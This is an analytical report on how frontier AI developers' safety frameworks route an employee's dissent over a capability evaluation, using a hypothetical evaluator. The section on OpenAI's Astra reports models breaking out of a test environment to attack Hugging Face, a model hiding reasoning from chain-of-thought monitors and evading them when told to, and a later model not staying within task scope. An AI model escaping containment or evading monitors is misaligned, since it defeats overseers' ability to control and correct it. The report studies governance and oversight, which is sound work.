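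AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports and their outcomes, the share made anonymously, complaints of retaliation, and the proportion of reporters who later left. Publishing such statistics is fairly common elsewhere. In a 2024 study cited by AIWI, 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

An annual count of reports would need careful interpretation. A year with no reports could mean that Anthropic followed its policy perfectly, that staff settled problems informally, or that nobody trusted the hotline. With only two or three reports, even a short description might identify the people involved. But Anthropic already has to give its board an account of these reports every quarter, so compiling an annual total would take little extra work.

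An outside check may be possible without publication. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to review whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could ask to see the file on each report and compare it with what the board heard. The review covers only procedure, so a well-documented investigation that reached the wrong answer would pass. The RSP does not require Anthropic to publish the review.

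## OpenAI's path from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive and the board

Anthropic's executives must pass staff comments to the board along with the risk report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent round of comments, so if Ruth worked there, she would have to convince the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or at least its chair, before anyone more senior was likely to hear her argument.

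The rules are in an appendix to version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI divides the powers there as follows:

| Who | Role | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises | "providing recommendations on potential next steps and any applicable risks" |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a person he designates) | Decides | "Making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" |
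| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Oversees | "can review decisions and otherwise require reports and information" |
| Board of directors | Can overrule | "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" |

### The group and its chair

The SAG is an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", so an evaluator like Ruth would probably not be on it. The framework does not name the members or set their number. Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this keeps some continuity while bringing in fresh perspectives.

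The chief executive therefore picks the people whose advice he can reject, and decides each year who stays. A member who had opposed two launches in the spring might reasonably wonder whether he would keep them on in the autumn. On the other hand, a chief executive is more likely to listen to advisers he chose, and a panel he ignored would not help Ruth.

The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and the framework has no voting rule. If four of seven members thought Ruth was right, the chair could still adopt the view of the other three. The framework doesn't require the SAG's written reasoning to mention disagreement among members, or require anyone to forward a minority view to leadership. A careful chair might do both anyway, but the rules allow a recommendation that omits Ruth's objection even if it persuaded several senior people at the company.

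### What reaches the group

Ruth's rerun would reach the SAG through the Capabilities Report, which should include "any noteworthy observations" relevant to the test results. If the drafters don't consider her forty repeated questions noteworthy and leave them out, her objection may not reach the SAG, because the framework gives her no right to write to it herself. But the SAG also reviews "all other relevant materials", so a member who had heard about her two pages could ask for them.

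If the report includes the rerun, Ruth has a fairly strong case. OpenAI regards any single attempt to measure a model's capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it aims to test models with the best supporting tools available. Ruth used a better tool, and the model got 78 percent of her forty questions right, which is above the warning score. But the score on the full test is still below it, so the SAG could conclude either that the model has the dangerous capability or that it lacks it, without breaking a rule.

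The SAG may also ask an outside expert to assess the evidence. In Ruth's case this would be a good use of a week, since a biologist who has trained novices could judge whether her setup was realistic. However, she cannot require the SAG to do this.

For a model that crosses the threshold, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the risk that remains and "any notable limitations with the information provided". Ruth's colleague, who expects there is a third way around the filter, could ask the drafters to include his doubt under that last item. The SAG then has to "strive" to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is reasonable for a company that releases models often, but it puts a request for a long laboratory study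 at a disadvantage when a less disruptive measure might be enough.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG itself makes the final decision. That could help an employee who believes that a supposedly minor update has made a model much more capable and that the company is about to skip the tests.

### The chief executive's answer

Suppose the chair agrees with Ruth and the SAG recommends a deep dive. Leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the framework does not require leadership to give the SAG a reason. Leadership can also act without the SAG, so a six-week deep dive does not by itself delay a launch planned for week four.

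The wording leaves some doubt about how far leadership's power extends. In the section on capabilities, OpenAI has the SAG "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold and then recommend safeguards. This could mean that leadership may reject the safeguards but not the finding. However, the appendix gives leadership "all final decisions", and this broader power would probably prevail because the SAG cannot enforce a finding.

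The framework's record-keeping clause does not cover leadership's reasons for departing from the advice. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for going ahead with major deployments, but it may redact or summarize that reasoning and need not disclose whether its advisers wanted more tests.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 goes a little further. OpenAI now documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG and outside experts. The clause does not require an executive to record what the SAG recommended or why he disagreed. An executive who had just turned down a deep dive could therefore leave it out of the document, though that would be awkward.

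Ruth is still better off than at Anthropic in one respect. If the SAG takes up her argument, the argument becomes part of a formal recommendation with a written rationale, which is harder to lose than a comment on an old draft.

### What the board committee sees

Under the framework, the SSC "will be given visibility into processes". The framework doesn't require anyone to send the committee a recommendation that leadership has rejected, and the SAG has no stated right to go to the committee on its own. The directors can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership", but those are the people whose decision they may want to question. Nothing in the text stops a director from calling the SAG's chair or Ruth.

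When the committee became an independent board committee in September 2024, OpenAI said that company executives would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, as Jay Peters reported for *The Verge*. At each briefing, a director could ask whether leadership had turned down any SAG recommendations. If nobody asks, Ruth's objection could end with the chief executive's refusal, and the directors might never know about the dispute.

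Accounts of the SSC's powers differ. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee reviews, while "the Board" can reverse a decision. The 2024 announcement gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. An Associated Press interview with the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, published in Fortune (2025), described a four-person panel that can halt releases it finds unsafe. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models.

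These descriptions are mostly compatible. The committee can presumably stop or delay a launch, while the full board can also substitute a different decision. "Final say" is misleading if it suggests that a launch needs the committee's approval. Under version 2, a launch that leadership has approved goes ahead unless the directors intervene.

It is also less clear than it used to be which board the framework means by "the Board", because the framework predates OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Since then, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled a company called OpenAI Group PBC, and each has its own board. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, with authority over safety practices at both organizations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's directors most likely now hold the power to reverse a decision, but OpenAI could remove the doubt with a small edit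 to the framework specifying which board it means.

### What other staff can see and report

An employee outside the SAG may request "a summary of the testing results and SAG recommendation", subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who learns from this summary that the SAG recommended a deep dive, and then sees the model go on sale the following week, can work out that leadership overruled the group.

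OpenAI does not specify when the summary becomes available, and it is of limited use if staff get it after a release. It may also leave out the reasoning. The limits on sensitive information are likely to matter most in biology. Anthropic gives its staff considerably more to read than OpenAI does.

For complaints, the framework refers staff to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and links to a copy dated October 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has since reported that OpenAI expanded that policy. The framework leaves it to that policy to specify who receives a report and whether staff have anonymity or protection from retaliation. It does not require anyone to tell the SSC about complaints.

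OpenAI promises to investigate only potential noncompliance, so the channel is not well suited to disagreements about judgment. Ruth would do better to point to a broken rule, and version 2 still has several rules on testing. If the drafters left her rerun out of the Capabilities Report, she could allege that they omitted a noteworthy observation. If the main test used an outdated search tool, she could cite the passage on using the best tools available, although OpenAI wrote only that its tests are "intended to" meet that standard. As at Anthropic, she therefore has an incentive to present an honest disagreement as somebody's breach.

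### From the 2023 beta to the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, labeled a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The framework limited the development and deployment of models according to their level of risk, and it created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a Preparedness team.

Version 2 introduced the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which at least give a critic a specific document to object to. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in decisions. It also gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break the safeguards. The decision-making appendix assigns no task to the Preparedness team. The SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", which gives OpenAI considerable freedom to move the staff who do the work.

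OpenAI kept version 2 of its Preparedness Framework when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. It has no provision on staff dissent, but some of its clauses could help a critic indirectly.

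One clause covers what happens after release. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", it will carry out a new assessment and update its report on the model, where European law applies. Suppose Ruth's full test, rerun in June with more time, gives a score of 71. She could argue that this result materially undermines the basis for accepting the risks, but the clause does not specify who decides whether she is right.

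Another clause lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, and the company must then assess its severity. This process suits an engineer who sees a model reach a system it should not have, but not an evaluator who thinks an incident might happen next year.

The Frontier Governance Framework also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of these risks for European purposes. Both they and the SSC receive material changes to the framework, so the SSC has a firmer right to hear about such a change than about a safety recommendation that the chief executive rejected.

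### Astra's release

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI applied these rules to Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed on August 7 that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This first public warning gave employees 27 days before the release on September 3, eleven more than they would have had from the announcement about pacing.

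When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it also said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, mentions the SAG or the SSC. Readers cannot tell from them whether the SAG recommended the release, whether its members were unanimous or what the directors asked. The SSC's clearance of Astra can only be inferred from its power to delay a launch. Сизов reported a week later that Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI had not responded when TechCrunch asked about his view of its approach.

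OpenAI's findings about Astra left room for disagreement. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for open-source AI. The incident became a major problem for the company, and OpenAI built a new test from it. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did so in the test. But OpenAI also found that Astra could better control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

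OpenAI judged the release acceptable because the model behaved better and monitoring added a second layer of protection. A careful employee could have accepted all these results and still concluded that a model this capable should wait until the monitors were more reliable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavorable finding, but it did not disclose whether any of its staff thought the release should wait.

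Astra also raised a question about whether OpenAI was complying with its own framework. For a model with Critical cyber capabilities, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it still linked to the 2025 version when it designated Astra.

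On August 7 OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. An employee could argue that this was not a halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls were the specification the framework called for. The first reply is somewhat weakened, because OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, but the second seems stronger. Either way, the dispute is about what the framework's text requires, so a report about it should qualify for investigation even though Ruth's original objection might not.

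### Who owns the risk assessment

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to The Next Web, neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

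Even if the Financial Times is right, the reorganization would not break the framework, because version 2 gives the preparedness team no formal role in decisions. It would still affect dissenting employees in practice. When one team is responsible for the assessments, an evaluator who loses an argument with her immediate lead can take it to the head of the team, whose main job is to get such findings right. Under the new arrangement she would presumably go to the research lead for biology and then to Jain. That may work just as well if those leads are independent of the launch schedule, but if they also have a product to ship, they would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate of risk.

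The Next Web also gives an argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Experts who sit with the engineers might get Ruth's test rerun in an afternoon. But staff have had to keep track of many personnel changes, and an objection can easily stall when the person raising it isn't sure who makes the decision. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

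### A specialist on the committee

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

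In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He described joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

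This is probably the most encouraging change of the year for Ruth. Christiano has worked on evaluating frontier models for the government, so he could follow her argument about time limits, recognize a weak answer from an executive, and know what to request next. But his appointment did not create a channel for her to reach the committee. He can weigh an objection only if an executive includes it in a briefing, he asks the right question, or an employee takes the risk of approaching him directly.

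Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's handling of internal disagreement does not yet meet that test. It could start by publishing how many SAG recommendations leadership rejected each year, which would reveal little about any model.

### The requirements added in August

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its rules for training and testing models internally. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires stronger isolation for risky workloads and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. By September it had also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place.

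If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An evaluator's written doubt does not trigger a comparable pause. OpenAI could hardly stop a training run every time an employee disagreed with a test, but it could delay a release until someone answers a qualified evaluator's documented objection.

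In late September, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a new Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Staff who press for delay on safety grounds can now cite that decision as a precedent.

The August requirements should also give employees more to report. Whether a team ran a test without monitoring is a matter of fact that should be clear from the logs. But OpenAI announced these requirements in blog posts, and its commitment to investigate covers violations of the Preparedness Framework. In August the company said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together. Until it does, an employee who reports a breach of the new rules may first have to argue that the framework includes those rules.

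## Provisions at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

These five companies publish less about their procedures than Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish enough for an outsider to follow Ruth's objection from one reader to the next. Google and xAI do not identify who accepts the remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that recently updated frameworks, including Google's and xAI's, "sometimes lack" clear decision authority.

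None of the five frameworks gives employees a procedure for disagreeing with a determination on its merits, but several have clauses written for other purposes that Ruth could use.

### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) governs the models that Google DeepMind develops. Evaluators first assess what a model could do without safeguards, using two kinds of threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, while Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, mark those that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

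If the model has reached either level, staff develop safeguards and write an assessment of the remaining risk. For a Critical level, they also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google then releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

Google does not identify that function any further. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that might review its plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 names no council. The same councils may still review the plans, but the framework does not specify who sits on them, how they reach decisions or whether an evaluator can address them.

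According to its changelog, version 3.1 added a three-sentence description of Google's governance structure. The description mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", which is the closest the text comes to giving Ruth a way to pursue her doubt. A safety reviewer who shared it could presumably escalate the case. Google does not specify who can start an escalation, or whether a disagreement among evaluators is reason enough for one.

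Ruth's objection might also come too early to reach anyone senior. When the first assessment finds that a model has reached neither level, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. The governance function reviews models that have reached a level, so if Ruth's team lead wins the argument about the forty questions, the framework does not require that review.

Ruth would have two useful arguments before that point. First, she could argue that the model has reached one of the alert thresholds Google sets slightly below its Critical levels. Google may use "expert assessments" as well as test results to judge this, so a specialist's persuasive memo could help, and staff would have to analyze the risk more closely if the model had reached the threshold. Second, she could argue that the model has reached the Tracked level for biological weapons. A material risk of smaller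 attacks would be enough to involve the governance function, and she might be able to show that risk even if she could not show that the model might help a novice cause a catastrophe.

Google can also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if staff judge that the model is still far from the Critical level and that its risks are acceptable. An employee who suspected the company of changing the threshold to fit the result would have good reason to object, but the framework does not identify who approves the change.

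In a dispute about safeguards, Google's governance function may consider that competitors already offer similar capabilities with weaker protections. Google's framework requires no extra approval when a decision relies heavily on this argument, whereas Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that does.

The provisions on records and disclosure don't help Ruth much either. A safety case must present the argument that the risk is acceptable, but Google does not require staff to attach objections to the safety case. The company aims to tell government authorities when a model at a Critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A disputed finding that the model is below that level would not trigger this disclosure.

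Google's framework has no clause on staff reports, anonymity or retaliation. At least once a year, Google assesses how well it has followed the framework, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. Those bodies could learn of a skipped test from this review, though possibly months after the model's release.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has the same title as the document OpenAI published three months later, but is considerably more useful to someone in Ruth's position.

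Microsoft's evaluators must document each test of a dangerous capability, including "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation". Ruth's observation that the model kept running out of time clearly raises such a concern, so it would belong in the official record whether or not her team lead accepted her conclusion. He could still word it weakly, because she has no right to state it in her own words. If he left it out, she could report a specific omission.

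The framework does not name the team that drafts the assessment, but it has internal experts who are "independent from the model development team" decide whether to involve qualified outsiders. If Ruth wanted a biologist to judge whether her setup was realistic, those experts would decide, rather than the people preparing the launch.

Each assessment ends in a rating of low, medium, high or critical. The rating is high if the model would meaningfully help someone with a general science education make a known biological weapon, and critical if it would significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person. Ruth's novice could fit either description, so two people who agreed with her about the test might still disagree about the rating.

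Staff may also consider factors outside the model, such as how much it adds to tools already available. So even if Ruth won the argument about time limits, the rating might stay the same for reasons unrelated to her test.

The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the assessments and a recommendation for deployment, but no one is required to write a case against it. The recommendation must make the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the release can proceed securely.

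The officers must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". Ruth does not doubt her colleagues' good faith, but an officer who took this duty seriously would probably read the note about time limits and ask why nobody had repeated the whole test.

Microsoft is the only one of the five to invite concerns about the framework itself. It encourages all employees to report "concerns relating to this framework and its implementation", and concerns about Microsoft's AI governance more broadly. An employee can report a threshold they think is wrong, or a failure to follow it. Ruth could submit her two pages without rewriting her disagreement as a breach.

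Ruth would have to use Microsoft's "existing internal reporting channels", which serve the whole company. They include an anonymous option, and Microsoft promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns. But the framework does not commit anyone to investigate a concern about a safety judgment, reply to it or forward it to the officers who will decide. The person who opens her report may mostly handle harassment complaints and expense claims, and would need to find a colleague who could follow an argument about laboratory troubleshooting, which could easily take too long with a launch a few weeks away.

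A second set of channels at Microsoft accepts reports from employees, customers and outsiders about "model performance and potential vulnerabilities or incidents". These reports seem more likely to reach engineers quickly. But the channels are for monitoring models and responding to incidents, so they are more useful to Ruth's colleague, if he finds another way around the filter, than to Ruth.

The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. An auditor could check whether evaluators had recorded their concerns about validity, but the board has no stated role in individual releases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that verifies before release that staff have addressed the risks appropriately, and Ruth's concern could also come up there.

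Microsoft publishes a model's risk rating and information about its evaluations and limitations. It does not promise to publish the evaluators' concerns about validity.

The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, had a section called "Oversight and reporting channels" months before California passed SB 53. The reporting provision therefore does not appear to be a reaction to that law.

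### Amazon

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from February 2025. It appears to be the company's latest, which would make it the oldest of the five companies' current frameworks. Amazon promised to review it at least once a year and update it as necessary. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, Amazon relies on the same framework to describe how it classifies risks from its Nova models.

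At Amazon, if a capability evaluation exceeds a threshold, the team that runs the evaluations must report it to the chief security officer, a company lawyer and the senior vice president whose staff are building the model. Amazon's "senior leadership" then reviews and approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision" on the release.

Having three readers is an advantage. The senior vice president wants the model to succeed, but the chief security officer and the lawyer have other responsibilities, and either could raise a difficult question. But Amazon does not define the "senior leadership" who decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, so the executive in charge of building it may well be among them.

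The evaluators may also work close to the people whose model they test. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed what was then Amazon's most capable model under this framework. They listed their affiliation as Amazon Nova Responsible AI, which suggests a team attached to the Nova models but does not establish whom they reported to.

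Ruth would have difficulty triggering the report. The duty covers "any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold", and the main test result was below its warning score. She could argue that her rerun was also an evaluation and that its 78 percent was above the warning score. Her team lead could reply that a warning score is not the threshold and that, by Amazon's own account, one evaluation is usually not enough for "an informed determination".

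The threshold is also demanding because the model has to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Forty questions about laboratory troubleshooting provide little evidence of whether a model can help with deployment.

If the team lead prevails, nobody has to tell the three executives about the rerun. Reviewers will look at the evaluation results "during launch processes", but Amazon does not say who these reviewers are or require the evaluators to list their doubts. Amazon therefore has a clear process for escalating an alarming result, but a much vaguer one for escalating a suspicion that a reassuring result is wrong.

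Amazon's framework does not provide for employees to raise concerns about it or about judgments made under it. The closest language is in an appendix on security, which lists "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame" among the principles of Amazon's security culture. These principles would also work well for disagreements about model risk, but Amazon states them as part of its ordinary protection of data and systems, where the typical case is presumably an employee who notices a suspicious login.

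That leaves Amazon's general channels for employee concerns. US law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously, so Amazon must have at least one such channel. The framework does not mention it, and an evaluator would have to find out whether the people who run the channel would consider a dispute about a biology test.

Amazon publishes information about its safety evaluations in documents such as model service cards, but it does not commit to disclosing reservations among the people who ran the evaluations.

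### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 7, 2026) is much more specific about who decides. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the risk assessments and the public reports about them. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and oversees the whole process. Before safeguards are in place, the two officers assign each model a risk level of "moderate or lower," "high," or "critical."

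Once the safeguards are ready, the relevant research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined by a multidisciplinary group "as needed". The officers can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Meta is inconsistent about whose approval is required. In one passage, the decision belongs to "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk", but in another, deployment depends on the Chief AI Officer's approval.

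Meta has no published rule for settling a disputed risk level. Findings at any stage "might prompt discussions via our centralized review process", which brings in senior decision-makers, but Meta does not specify who can ask for a discussion, who takes part or how it ends. Meta used the same process under its earlier *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*.

If the two officers disagreed, the Chief AI Officer would presumably prevail because he supervises the Director. That officer, Alexandr Wang, is also leading the company's push to advance its AI, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

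Meta's default for cyberattack risk favors staff who doubt that a model is safe. Evaluators start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high until staff have completed harder and more realistic tests, and will not go ahead with the planned deployment in the meantime. Evaluators do not have to persuade anyone to get this delay, because staff who want the lower rating must produce the evidence for it.

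There is no equivalent rule for biology, but Meta has treated uncertainty there similarly. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, Meta rated its new model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to the harms it had defined. In July, Meta applied the same reasoning to biology and cyberattacks in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Both times, Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

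By that standard, Ruth might only need to raise a doubt that her colleagues could not resolve. But winning might not delay the launch much. Version 2 changed the measure for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for a critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so more now depends on whether the safeguards work.

Ruth's colleague, who expects a third way around the filter, would struggle to win that argument. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely on at least 80 percent of questions in a biology test, falling to 40 percent under a typical range of attacks. Meta also intends to ensure that the model consistently refuses under the most advanced attacks "that have been discovered". A weakness he had found would therefore count, but the officers would have to trust his judgment for one he only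 expected to matter.

Ruth has an unusually good argument at Meta, because the company promises a "generous token budget" for tests in which a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, so the budget limits how long it can work. The limit should be the most text the model can handle at once, or the point where more tokens no longer improve its performance. Staff must also check the records of these tests for "easily-fixable agent failures".

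Ruth's model was still improving when it got more time. If her test counts as agentic, she could fairly claim that the team had not followed the framework. These facts could support a noncompliance report at Meta, while at Google they would make her a dissenter.

The evaluator's observation about time limits also has a better chance of becoming public at Meta. Meta's reports must describe the time and resources that evaluators spent drawing out a model's abilities, and disclose "any known issues" that could keep test results from carrying over to real-world risks. When it announced these reports, Meta promised to explain "where our evaluations fell short". A careful drafter would mention the time limits under any of these commitments, but none requires the drafter to add that an evaluator thought the limits changed the conclusion.

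Meta's arrangements for complaints are weaker. It has a general whistleblower policy, but in April it was still developing a protocol for reports of noncompliance with the framework and of substantial dangers to the public. Under the protocol, employees could report confidentially or anonymously, and the company would update them on the status of their report and any steps taken. Such updates would be valuable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises them in its safety framework.

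However, every report would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Two of the three assign risk levels and approve releases. Meta describes no other route for a complaint about one of them, whereas Anthropic lets an employee choose a different leader.

Anonymity would partly protect Ruth, but the officers could probably guess who had rerun forty questions. She would also have to decide how far to trust Meta's promise not to retaliate, given that the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

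Meta's board has general oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance, but Meta's framework does not require anyone to show the board a disputed rating. Even changes to the framework need confirmation only from the same two officers, whereas changes to Anthropic's framework need its board's approval.

### xAI

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30. The company promises to document its risk assessments and to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". It does not identify who drafts the assessments, who reviews them or who makes that determination.

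xAI's framework does refer to "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing the risks xAI has identified and for watching for critical incidents or imminent threats. The framework does not give their names, job titles or number, and it does not give them the power to accept a risk or stop a release. A risk owner for biology would be the obvious person to receive Ruth's two pages, but she would need to find out who that was.

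Once she found someone to read her complaint, she could cite xAI's statement that its final decision should reflect all the evidence, "including how robust and reliable the evaluation methods were", which is what her complaint is about. The company also applies a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, so she could argue that a score of 64 against a warning level of 70 leaves very little margin if the test understated the model's ability.

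xAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a critical incident or imminent threat. This would cover an engineer who discovered that someone was using the model to plan an attack, but Ruth has no incident to report and only believes that the model could contribute to one.

Elsewhere, xAI lists "(anonymous) reporting channels" among the methods it may use to monitor models already on the market. It does not specify there whether employees can use them, and in context they seem intended mainly for people outside the company.

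xAI's earlier framework, dated December 30, 2025, had a clearer provision. It allowed employees "to anonymously report concerns about nonadherence", with protection from retaliation (xAI, 2025). The June text omits that sentence. The old provision would have covered a colleague's report that the team had skipped a test, but not Ruth's original objection, which alleged no breach.

The December framework also set numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. Employees could check whether a model met these limits, even if they disagreed with them. The June framework refers to risk tiers and overall judgment but gives no such numbers. It therefore leaves staff more to disagree about, and its published text offers less protection to those who disagree.

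### Explicit provisions, general channels and silence

None of the five frameworks has an explicit provision for dissent, which would let an employee contest a determination and have someone consider the objection. Microsoft comes closest, because its evaluators must record doubts about their own tests and its staff can report concerns without alleging a breach. But it does not link either of these to a decision on the employee's objection.

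A general channel for concerns is a weaker arrangement. Microsoft clearly has one that covers its framework. Meta has a whistleblower policy and was developing a channel for reporting noncompliance. xAI's reference to employee escalation also fits this category, but it covers only incidents and threats.

Google and Amazon say nothing about staff concerns over their frameworks, although safety frameworks usually cover governance. METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, including earlier or current versions of the five covered here, and found some form of accountability provision in all of them.

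Google and Amazon may still have internal practices for handling staff disagreement that their frameworks don't mention. Frameworks mostly describe what a company does with its models, while rules about how employees raise complaints usually belong in a code of conduct or personnel policy. Google's safety reviewers, for example, may regularly debate objections even though its framework doesn't say so. Anthropic had a process for reporting noncompliance before it published the policy that governs that process.

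Companies also have a legal reason to leave good practices out of their published frameworks. Because SB 53 makes these frameworks binding, a company that promises to answer every objection within five days could violate the law by answering late. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep answering objections but not to promise it in print. For the same reason, xAI's removal of the sentence does not prove that it closed its anonymous channel.

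An unpublished practice is still less useful to Ruth than a published one. She may not know about it, especially if she is new. She cannot point to it when a manager says the time for comments has passed, and the company can end it without publishing a record of the change. Outsiders cannot tell a company with a good private procedure from one with none.

### The differences that matter most

The most important difference is probably whether the person who accepts the risk also controls the people who assess it. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director responsible for the assessments, helps assign the risk level, approves the release and receives the complaints. An employee who failed to persuade him would have no other decision-maker named in the framework to turn to, though a fair-minded officer could handle all of these roles well.

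Microsoft gives the decision to the executives who run its governance program. They should be somewhat removed from the launch, although their delegates might be closer to it. Amazon includes the head of model development among the first readers but adds two executives from outside that team. Outsiders cannot tell how removed the decision-makers at Google and xAI are from the launch.

The companies also differ in whether reassuring findings reach senior staff. Ruth complains that her colleagues have underestimated the risk, and Google's and Amazon's procedures are least likely to escalate that kind of error. Google's governance function has a required role once a model reaches a threshold, and Amazon's evaluators must alert executives once a result exceeds one. Meta's two officers assign a risk level to every frontier model, including those they rate moderate or lower. Their review would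 probably help Ruth more than an anonymous hotline would.

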